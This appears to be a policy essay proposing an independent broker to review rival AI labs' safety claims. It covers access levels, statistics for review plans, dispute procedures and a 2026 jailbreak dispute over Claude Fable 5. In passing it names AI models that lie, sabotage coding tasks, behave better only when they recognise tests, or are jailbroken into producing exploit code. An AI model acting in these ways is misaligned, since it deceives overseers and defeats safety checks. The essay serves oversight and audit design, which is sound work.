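API tests cannot settle a whole safety argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's 13 scheming tasks could only supply evidence for or against part of that argument. Anthropic had an internal review team and METR assess whether the argument as a whole was sound.

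OpenAI has since agreed to give four independent evaluators much deeper access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive saved versions of models from training, source code, training and evaluation data, and records from monitoring systems, and can question the researchers responsible. A competitor is unlikely to get the same access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the labs worry that even independent evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

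### The five questions for direct testing

| Question | The 2025 exercise | The 2026 draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the material? | Each lab receives API access to the other's public models | The same, with unreleased models excluded |
| On what terms? | Terms the two labs agreed, with some safety filters relaxed | A binding contract under which neither keeps the other's data |
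| Who examines it? | The rival lab, with tests it chose itself | The rival lab |
| Who decides disagreements? | Nobody | No arbiter reported; a court could enforce the contract |
| Who learns the result? | Both labs, then the public | Not reported |

Several tasks fall to nobody in the 2025 exercise, and the reported terms of the draft do not assign them either:

- Choosing common tests. Each lab used its own, so a weakness that neither had thought to look for could go unnoticed.
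- Checking the grading. OpenAI corrected its jailbreak results itself, and no outsider had to confirm that it had found all the errors.
- Reconciling the results. The differing verdicts on o4-mini still stand side by side.
- Confirming repairs. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and harder to misuse, and Anthropic reported progress on the same problems in Claude Opus 4.1, but each was assessing its own new model.
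- Deciding what a serious finding requires. A lab that learns that its model helps to plan attacks can restrict the model, retrain it or leave it on sale, and the rival that found the problem has no say.

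## How a broker would receive both labs' material and set the terms

A broker could do the jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic assigned to nobody in 2025, such as choosing common tests and checking the grading. It would have no standard procedure to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outsiders should assess a frontier lab, how much they should examine or how they should disclose the results. But recent proposals for auditing AI labs contain many of the rules a broker would need, and there have been comparable reviews in medicine and air-pollution research.

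### Two submissions

Suppose Lab A's AI agents have made 1,600 attempts over a month to make the lab's unreleased model less deceptive. With the best training method they found, the model lied in 5% of test conversations, down from 20%. Lab B's agents have built a monitor, a separate AI system that reads what coding agents do and raises an alarm when one sabotages its task. The monitor caught 90 of the 100 acts of sabotage Lab B planted.

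Each lab wants to rely on its result in a safety case, but its staff have read only a few of the agents' records. The labs agree to have both results checked, and they hire a broker.

### Intake and classification

Each lab sends the broker a claim that a test could prove wrong, such as "our method reduces lies to 5% of conversations", along with the supporting files, the records of every attempt (including the failures) and any weaknesses the lab already knows about. The broker's staff check both packages against the agreed list and send them to reviewers only when both are complete. Otherwise Lab B could wait to see how strictly the reviewers treat Lab A, then trim its own submission.

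The models stay on the labs' own computers. The broker records a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so reviewers can confirm they are testing the right version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, similarly calls for auditors in all but the most basic audits to check that the model they examine is the one the company deploys.

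The labs then label the sensitive parts of their files. A brokered review needs two separate labels, one for material that could help someone cause harm and one for material that could help a competitor. The Forum's three tiers for biological test results use only a single scale, from public to private. Lab B's examples of sabotage are dangerous to publish, but a vetted researcher from Lab A could read them without learning any trade secrets. Lab A's training recipe may be harmless to the public but very valuable to Lab B, so an independent academic can read it but Lab B's staff should not.

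A lab has an incentive to label too much as secret, so the broker must be able to challenge a label. The broker should also return any release dates or prices unread, because holding them creates antitrust risk.

### What each form of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, reviewers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets reviewers train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens all of the model's inner workings to reviewers.

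*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that auditors struggle to find unusual failures when they can only send a system requests and read its answers. It also called for "outside-the-box" access, meaning contextual information about the system. This context is especially important when AI agents do the research, because only the records show how many methods the agents tried and which results they discarded.

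A broker can choose among six practical arrangements, or combine them. The table applies them to Lab A's claim about deception.

| Form of access | What reviewers learn | What they cannot check | Main risk to Lab A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The claim and the main scores | Anything behind the scores | Very little |
| Redacted report | Methods, sample sizes and detailed scores | Whether the missing passages change the picture | Readers may guess what Lab A removed |
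| API | How the model behaves in the reviewers' own tests | How Lab A trained it, and what failed | Reviewers may obtain dangerous answers or clues to the model's design |
| On-site reading | Full records, with staff at hand to explain them | Whether the experiment works when someone repeats it | Readers remember what they saw |
| Secure enclave | Results of the reviewers' own programs, run on the real model | Anything the agreed programs do not report | Flaws in a technology that is still new |
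| Clean team | Whatever the other forms show, with a rival's expertise to interpret it | Whatever the chosen form of access hides | Rival staff carry know-how home |

Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who sees a model's word probabilities through an API may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. For on-site reading, they list precautions from other industries, including escorts, document rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which file.

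A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where reviewers can run their tests on the lab's model. The reviewers never get a copy of the model, the lab never sees the tests, and only the agreed results come out. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any process on a model without copying its parameters. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves with PySyft software, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, only on small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations.

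A clean team is a group of vetted people who may read confidential material but take no part in decisions it could influence. Companies use such teams to examine businesses they may buy. In a brokered review, three of Lab B's researchers could check Lab A's method under a contract that bars them from passing details to their employer. They would understand the work better than most outsiders, but they would also remember it when they returned to their own research. The broker could require Lab B to keep the three away from research on deception for six months, but Lab B might not want to spare them for that long.

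For Lab A's claim, the best combination is probably API access to the versions of the model from before and after the training, and on-site reading of the agents' records. An enclave suits Lab B's monitor, which may be small enough for current enclave tools. The enclave would also hide the reviewers' new examples of sabotage from Lab B, which could otherwise train the monitor to recognise them.

### Reviewers and the analysis plan

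*Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they examine and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. It would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks, because there are few experts and many of them own shares in AI companies. A review of two rivals needs a stricter rule, because a reviewer who owns shares in Lab B may gain if Lab A gets a bad report. The lead reviewer should therefore have no stake in either lab.

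The reviewers will need AI tools to get through 1,600 sets of records. Uploading Lab A's records to Lab B's commercial model would send Lab A's secrets through its rival's computers, while Lab A's own model may share the agents' blind spots. Running an openly available model on the broker's own machines avoids both problems, although that model may be less capable.

Before the reviewers run any tests, they write down their questions, measures and pass marks in an analysis plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends registering such a plan in advance, as scientists do, so that nobody can pick a standard to fit the result. For Lab A, the plan might call for 400 new conversations. If Lab A also used 400, chance alone would rarely separate the two results by more than three percentage points:

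margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03

Here 0.05 is the rate of lying that Lab A claims, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The reviewers can therefore commit to counting any rate up to 8% as confirmation of the claim and any higher rate as a failure to confirm it. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, so 400 variations on the same few scenarios would not be enough. Lab B's 100 planted acts give a margin of about eight points, which is a good reason to test the monitor on a larger set.

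The plan also has to set how many of the agents' records people will read. If the agents cheated in 2% of their attempts, a random sample of 150 records would very probably include at least one case:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The reviewers would still have to recognise the cheating, and they would need some freedom to depart from the plan. If the records suggest that Lab A's model has learned to spot test conversations and lies less only in those, the reviewers should investigate with extra tests and label those tests as unplanned.

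### Draft findings, reply and publication

Each lab receives the draft about its own work and has ten working days to respond. It can correct factual errors, supply evidence the reviewers missed and point out passages that would be dangerous to publish. It does not see the draft about its rival, because it could use that draft in its marketing.

Suppose the reviewers find lies in 36 of 400 conversations, or 9%, which is too many to pass. Lab A replies that the reviewers left out an instruction that the model always receives in normal use. The reviewers add it, repeat the test and find lies in 28 conversations, or 7%. The final report should give both figures and Lab A's explanation, because a reader may want to know that the method depends on that instruction. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise proposes keeping a company's responses in the audit record where appropriate. If Lab A and the reviewers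 still disagree, the broker has to settle the dispute.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, conclusions and thoroughness. If the company writes its own summary, the auditor would confirm that it is fair. The broker can give the rival lab the same summary as the public and publish both reports on the same day.

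### Terms to settle before anyone submits

Six terms need to be in writing before the broker receives any files, because neither lab will agree to a rule once it expects the rule to put it at a disadvantage.

- Scope. The terms name the claim, the model version and the questions the reviewers will leave aside. Otherwise Lab A could advertise a check of one training method as proof that its whole model is safe.
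- Conflicts of interest. Reviewers disclose their shares, past jobs and income from either lab. In other fields, auditors treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of their annual fees as a threat to their independence, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, although so small an industry may need a higher limit. If the broker skips this step, the lab with the worse result can find a reviewer's old contract and dismiss the verdict.
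- Symmetry. The labs' files will differ, but reviewers must be able to test each main result equally well. If Lab A hands over its failed runs and Lab B sends only a summary, Lab B's work will look cleaner because nobody could see its faults.
- Funding. Each lab pays half the cost to the broker in advance and cannot get it back. A lab that still owes money when it reads the draft has a way to put pressure on the reviewers.
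- Deadlines. The case might need 10 working days for intake and classification, 10 for the plan, 20 for testing, 10 for replies and 5 for publication, which makes 55 days or 11 weeks. Without a timetable, a lab could answer questions slowly until the model is obsolete and the report no longer matters.
- Publication. A lab can ask the broker to remove dangerous details or trade secrets, but it cannot stop the verdict. If either lab had a veto, only favourable reports would appear.

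The 20 days for testing match the EU's code of practice, which, according to Charnock and colleagues, calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. In practice, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The cost is hard to predict. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one in which auditors gather most of the evidence themselves would cost $1 million or more. Two of the more thorough audits would cost the labs at least $2 million in total. Continuous audits that could detect serious deception might cost several million dollars a year.

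### Three precedents

No two frontier labs are publicly known to have completed a review like this, but other fields have tried most of its parts. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (Health Effects Institute, 2000) describes how the institute, which is funded by both government and industry, checked two disputed air-pollution studies. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Yale University Open Data Access project (YODA) gave two teams the same data on a Medtronic bone-growth product. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains why pilots in the United States report safety problems to NASA.

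| Question | Health Effects Institute | YODA | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the material? | The institute and the team it chose | Yale, which passed it to both teams | NASA, which does not police aviation |
| On what terms? | A signed agreement on access, ownership and confidentiality | Full trial data, with no direct contact between the teams and Medtronic | Confidentiality and limited immunity |
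| Who examines it? | A team led from the University of Ottawa | Teams in York and Oregon | NASA's analysts |
| Who decides disagreements? | The institute's panels oversaw the work, and the original authors could publish comments | Nobody; each team published its own conclusions | NASA does not rule on who was at fault |
| Who learns the result? | The public | The public | Aviation and the public, without the reporter's name |

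### Air pollution and the Health Effects Institute

The Six Cities study followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years, and the American Cancer Society study followed about 552,000 for seven. Both linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. In 1997, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on them to set new pollution limits. Industry and members of Congress wanted outsiders to check the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

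Harvard University and the American Cancer Society turned to the Health Effects Institute, which typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines, so neither side could easily claim that the other had bought the result. The institute appointed an expert panel with no members from the original studies, but it did not automatically reject people who had spoken publicly about the proposed limits. Thirteen teams applied to do the work, and the panel chose a Canadian group led by Daniel Krewski after checking for ties to the original authors and for research meant to advance a position on the limits.

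In March 1998, everyone involved signed a memorandum on access. The original authors kept ownership of their data, while Krewski's team owned the new data it produced. The team had to work in a dedicated secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original authors answered questions and commented on the analysis plan, but took no part in the reanalysis. They also had the right to comment on the results, and the institute printed their comments with the report.

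The team first tried to reproduce the original relative risks (the death rate at the highest pollution level divided by the rate at the lowest, adjusted for factors such as smoking).

| Study | Original relative risk | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

An audit of the records also found a programming error that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time in the Six Cities study, but the error did not change the conclusion. The team could not audit the air-quality data in the Cancer Society study, so it built a new set from historical measurements and got essentially the same results.

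The team reproduced the numbers, but how to interpret them remained open. When the team added sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, to its calculations, the link between fine particles and deaths weakened. The link also tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school. Reviewers of Lab A's method could likewise confirm the 5% figure and still doubt that the training removed the model's tendency to deceive.

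The process took more than three years. Harvard made its request in April 1997, the parties took 11 months to agree on access, and the report came out in July 2000. In its *HEI Written Comments*, the Health Effects Institute called the approach "a highly cost-intensive undertaking" and advised using it only when there is no other way to evaluate a study. It also warned that researchers often cannot fully repeat a study using data stripped of personal details. A broker that accepts heavily redacted records would have a similar problem.

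### Medtronic and the two teams

Medtronic sold a protein called rhBMP-2 that surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine. By 2011 there was good reason to distrust the published evidence on it. Experts had found that authors with financial ties to Medtronic reported many times fewer complications than appeared in US Food and Drug Administration reports, according to Medical Xpress (2013). *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* recounts that one critical review put the complication rate at 20% to 70%, and that a Senate inquiry found the company had been heavily involved in writing and editing journal articles.

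Medtronic agreed in August 2011 to give YODA its data. It also gave Yale a $2.5 million grant, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *This just in*. Yale chose and paid the reviewers, so Medtronic funded the work without hiring the people who judged its product.

In December, teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University received records on 2,091 patients from 17 trials. They had the same research aims but wrote separate plans and didn't see each other's methods or findings until publication. They sent their questions through a coordinator at Yale. A Medtronic representative was among those who commented on the drafts in 2012. Both reviews appeared in June 2013, 22 months after the company's agreement.

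The teams largely agreed that the product had little or no clinical benefit over a bone graft, but some of their figures differed. A relative figure of 1 means no difference from the comparison group, and the ranges show statistical uncertainty.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion after 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25), all types of surgery combined | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) and 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41), for two types separately |
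| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer at up to 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York found a clear improvement in fusion because it pooled all types of surgery, while Oregon analysed them separately and had fewer patients in each group. Oregon reported a raised cancer risk at 24 months, a time point York did not report, but urged caution because the cancers were of different kinds. Low and colleagues consider both approaches defensible. If only one team had reviewed the data, readers would not have seen that other choices were possible.

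Readers can treat two such reports as one even after publication. *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* reports that the YODA analyses found no significant difference in fusion at 24 months, which fits Oregon's result but not York's. Low and colleagues' detailed comparison did not appear until 2017. A broker that appoints two teams should therefore publish a comparison with their reports. A second team would also make the labs' review considerably more expensive, so it makes most sense when a release depends on the claim under review.

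### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which had no way to warn other airlines, according to NASA (2021). Connell (2016), who ran NASA's reporting system, adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the information too.

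The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it. The FAA can punish pilots who break its rules, and many in aviation also believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. A year after starting the programme, the FAA brought in NASA as what Eisenbraun calls an "honest broker".

Under the original system, NASA's staff first looked for reports of crimes and accidents, which they passed to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. They removed identifying details from all other reports, aiming to finish within 72 hours, and returned the strip with the pilot's name as a receipt. The FAA agreed not to discipline anyone over an incident reported in time, with exceptions for cases such as gross negligence. By July 2016, the system had received more than 1.3 million reports, according to Connell.

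The system was not completely separate from the regulator. The FAA pays for it, while NASA pays its director, an arrangement that NASA (2017) says assures independence. In 1979, the head of the FAA tried to end the immunity because he thought it interfered with enforcement. The aviation community objected strongly, and he accepted a compromise. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* still includes limited immunity among the system's protections.

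Labs, like pilots, have reason to be cautious about what they report to anyone who can punish them, as the Forum argues about near misses. If Lab A expects a regulator to see the files, it may send only its successful attempts. The broker should therefore have no power to fine the lab or block a release. The terms can still make narrow exceptions, such as requiring the broker to alert the authorities if the files show that someone has stolen a model.

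The anonymity NASA gives pilots would be much harder to copy. One pilot among thousands can remain unknown, but if a broker announces a review of two labs and describes a model that lies, people will soon work out whose it is. NASA also collects reports to learn from them, whereas a broker has to reach a verdict on each claim.

### Where the analogies fail

The pollution and Medtronic reviews examined records of past events, such as the deaths in the Six Cities study, which could not change while Krewski's team worked. Lab A, however, could retrain its model several times during an 11-week review, and Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly even in 20 business days. Testing a frozen copy keeps the test fair, but the verdict may not apply to the product customers use.

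*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when an important assumption changes. There is no agreement yet on how large the change must be. In the invented case, the report could state that it lapses if Lab A changes the training method or trains the model further. The broker could also keep its tests secret and rerun them on the next version, which would take days instead of weeks because the plan and reviewers would already be in place.

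The labs' material is also more dangerous than the data from the pollution studies, where a leak would have violated the participants' privacy. Lab B's examples of sabotage might show people how to hurt others, and so might the harmful answers that reviewers get from a model with its filters off. YODA later made the Medtronic data available to other researchers on request, so they could check the work of both teams. A broker for AI labs could seldom be so open, so the public would have to place more trust in the few people the broker had cleared to see the evidence.

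Neither review examined the work of two competitors at the same time. Medtronic was the only company whose data YODA's teams were reviewing, and the pollution researchers were not selling rival products. The rules for treating both labs equally are therefore the least tested part of the design. If Lab A could withdraw after reading a harsh draft, the broker would publish a report on Lab B's work and none on Lab A's. Before either lab sees a draft, both should therefore give up the right to withdraw.

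## How a broker would settle disputes

A lab may still disagree with the reviewers after replying to an unfavourable draft. Lab A, whose model lied in 7% of conversations when the reviewers repeated their test, might argue that the conversations were unrealistic, that the remaining lies are harmless, or that the report should wait for the next version of the model. These objections need different kinds of answer, so a broker that sent them all to one panel would be slow to settle the simple ones and poorly qualified to judge some of the others.

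### Why disputes will be routine

Even good reviewers will often raise false alarms, because most claims that labs choose to submit are probably sound. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of 1,000 submissions have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer catches 70% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

flawed and flagged = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 35

sound but flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 95

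chance that a flag is right = 35 ÷ (35 + 95) ≈ 27%

A lab that contested every flag would be right almost three times out of four, so the broker shouldn't treat an objection as a sign of bad faith. A lab that made 40 submissions a year could expect about five flags, of which one or two would be correct.

A second reviewer who works independently makes a flag much more reliable, provided that both have to agree:

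flawed, and both flag it = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.70² = 24.5

sound, but both flag it = 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10² = 9.5

chance that a double flag is right = 24.5 ÷ (24.5 + 9.5) ≈ 72%

However, the two reviewers would disagree about 192 submissions, nearly six times as many as they would both flag, and 21 of these have a serious flaw. If the broker acted only when both reviewers flagged a submission, it would miss those 21 and the four or five flawed ones that neither reviewer noticed, which together are half of all the flawed submissions. The broker therefore needs a way to resolve disagreements between reviewers as well as objections from a lab.

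The 72% also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If both use the same AI model to read the agents' records, the same harmless oddity may mislead them both. Suppose the second reviewer in effect repeats the first one's verdict on half the submissions and works independently on the other half:

flawed, and both flag it = 50 × (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.49) ≈ 29.8

sound, but both flag it = 950 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 52.3

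chance that a double flag is right = 29.8 ÷ (29.8 + 52.3) ≈ 36%

Most of the benefit of a second reviewer is lost. If the second reviewer always repeated the first, the figure would fall back to 27%. The broker should therefore ask reviewers which AI tools they used, and have at least one reviewer use a different model or read the records without AI.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of flawed work. If 20% of submissions had a serious flaw, a single flag would be right about 64% of the time. No real figure exists for reviews between rival labs, so a broker should count flawed submissions from its first case.

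### Five kinds of dispute

| What the parties disagree about | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a finding is real | Lab A blames the 7% on badly written test conversations | Replication |
| How severe it is | Lab B rates a jailbreak as low and the reviewers rate it as high | A severity scale chosen in advance |
| Whether it was in scope | Reviewers testing for deception find that the model also helps with malware | Expert determination |
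| When the broker may disclose it | Lab B wants another three months to fix a flaw | A default deadline |
| Whether someone broke the terms | Lab A suspects that a reviewer took its training recipe to Lab B | Arbitration |

Replication suits a dispute about facts. The broker gives the frozen model to a second team that has not seen the first team's figure. That team writes new conversations and applies the same pass mark, which was 8% in Lab A's case. If it also finds about 7%, Lab A's complaint about the conversations becomes much weaker. Replication takes days if the team only has to question a model, but it may be impractical if the team has to repeat the training.

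Companies use expert determination to settle narrow technical questions, such as the value of shares in a takeover. They agree in advance to accept one independent specialist's answer, and the specialist usually works from documents without a hearing. A specialist could read the review terms and decide within a week whether the malware finding belongs in the report.

A finding can be real and harmful but still out of scope. Anthropic, for example, does not intend Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block fraud that involves no malware, and it does not try to stop people from making Claude reveal its standing instructions. If the specialist rules a dangerous finding out of scope, the broker should still tell the lab about it privately.

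Arbitration is closer to a trial. One or more private judges hear evidence from both sides and issue a ruling, which courts will normally enforce. An accusation that a reviewer stole a training recipe needs arbitration because it depends on witnesses and computer logs, and the loser may owe a lot of money. The arbitrator should come from outside the broker, whose own staff handled the files and may be among the suspects.

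One finding can lead to several disputes. Lab B might deny that a jailbreak works, then call it minor, then ask for more time. The countdown to disclosure should continue during these disputes, or the lab could gain months by raising its objections one after another.

### Disclosure and the CERT Coordination Center

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products have argued for decades about when to disclose those flaws. A finder who publishes at once may help attackers, but if the finder waits for the company to act, it may never do so. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, often mediates. It passes the finder's report to the companies affected, helps them exchange technical details and publishes a note about the flaw.

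CERT/CC's default policy is to disclose a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the company has a fix. It may publish sooner if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard that many products depend on. It tells the companies its plans and will negotiate another date, but it makes the final decision itself.

CERT/CC cannot fine a company, order it to repair a product or make it answer an email. It also can't stop someone who finds a flaw from publishing independently. Its influence comes from setting a deadline after which it publishes a note about the flaw by default, even if the company hasn't repaired it. The company therefore can't delay publication by doing nothing, and has a reason to come forward and explain why it needs longer.

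CERT/CC has already applied this process to AI, publishing a note in April 2025 on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. But the 45-day rule suits jailbreaks less well than ordinary software flaws. A company can usually fix a software flaw with an update, after which publishing the details does little harm to customers who install it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present. A broker that published a working technique on day 45 might therefore help attackers exploit models that nobody can fully fix.

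The broker can avoid this by publishing at the deadline only that a flaw exists, how severe it is and whether the lab has responded. It would keep the technique for exploiting the flaw confidential for as long as it remains dangerous. The lab would still have a reason to act before the deadline, to avoid embarrassment.

Most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Gleave. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unusually open, because people can submit findings without signing a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. They can also publish their findings, but only after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. If the two sides cannot agree on a date, someone like CERT/CC would need to set one.

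### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak took a frontier model off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had advance notice of the release and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

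Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that Amazon shared the findings with Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised them with officials during a call that was already scheduled. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Jassy was the first to raise the concern, and also mentions worries about unauthorised Chinese access. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials too. Amazon would not discuss the details, but said governments often seek its advice on security risks.

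Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. Both could be true if the earlier talks were vague, but it is unclear whether Anthropic had a fair chance to answer the evidence.

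Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

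Five parties judged the finding or the safeguards, and none of them was a neutral body that both sides had accepted beforehand.

| Who judged | What they concluded | Their connection to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The jailbreak threatened national security, according to Axios's sources | It is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models |
| The administration | The threat justified taking both models away from foreign nationals | It had previously clashed with Anthropic over military use and chip exports |
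| Anthropic | The bypass was narrow and gave no ability unique to Mythos | It sells the model |
| Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security | The government's response was "way out of line" with the research report | Anthropic gave her the report |
| The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic | It belongs to the department that issued the order |

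CAISI's reported opinion concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it does not settle how severe Amazon's finding was. Safeguards that are excellent overall can still have a weakness, whether serious or minor.

Anthropic's own account also changed as it learned more. On 12 June it wrote that it had seen a demonstration involving a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This made the finding sound more serious, but by then Anthropic also had better evidence for its defence. It had tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

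Outsiders had trouble following the argument as it happened. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested on 26 June. It reported that Anthropic thought the claim rested only on "verbal evidence". In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic did complain that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but it also said it had read a written report that it believed was the basis for the order.

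The two sides settled without a public ruling. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic had earlier redirected certain risky prompts to a less advanced model as a stopgap.

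A broker could have quickly done the most useful part of this work, which was to repeat Amazon's test and then run the same tasks on a fixed list of other models to see how much Fable 5 added beyond them. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, so sceptics had to trust the company with the most to gain from the result. While the tests ran, the parties could have relied on a narrow block like the stopgap instead of choosing between full access and none.

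The administration might not have waited. Officials who believe that a model threatens national security will not defer to a private body, and they may have information that it lacks. But an independent result would at least have given them better evidence than the conflicting claims of Amazon and Anthropic. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but its agreement did not provide anyone for them to consult about severity.

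### Common benchmarks for severity

Within a week of the suspension, Politico reported that Anthropic and the White House were developing common benchmarks for judging future jailbreaks. Transformer, quoting the article, said the benchmarks would cover how far a jailbreak bypassed the safeguards, what abilities it exposed and what practical consequences followed. It was unclear whether CAISI was involved.

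Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the company that reported the jailbreak was helping to write the scale for rating future ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

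Anthropic published its draft of the scale in July. It uses nearly the same four measures as the Forum's later Jailbreak Rating Framework, and the total score sets a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0, however easy it is to find.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could, but one that led a model to find it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

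The rule is sensible, but it also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If other models could do everything Amazon had reported, the capability gain would be zero and the finding would be merely informational. A government assessor might reply that the important fact was that a safeguard had failed and could fail again on something worse. The comparison can also hide a danger common to all the models, because if five models help with the same attack, each shows no capability gain over the other four.

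Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026) calls Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework strikingly similar. In the Forum's version, a score of zero means that ordinary security practice should deal with a jailbreak, not that a lab can ignore it. This partly answers the worry about shared dangers.

CNAS proposes a different set of measures, including depth, which is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task that an AI agent carries out alone. Two honest assessors could rate the same jailbreak differently because they used different scales.

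They could also disagree about what counts as a "universal" jailbreak. Anthropic stated in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Both statements can be correct if that jailbreak was narrow, but a reader could easily think they contradict each other.

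The review terms should therefore specify the scale, its version, the definition of "universal", the models to use for comparison and who may override the calculated score. Anthropic's draft allows the calculated level to be raised, for instance when no quick repair exists, but never lowered. It does not specify who may raise it. A developer would have little reason to raise the severity of a jailbreak in its own model, while a finder might rate every jailbreak critical.

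### What makes a ruling stick

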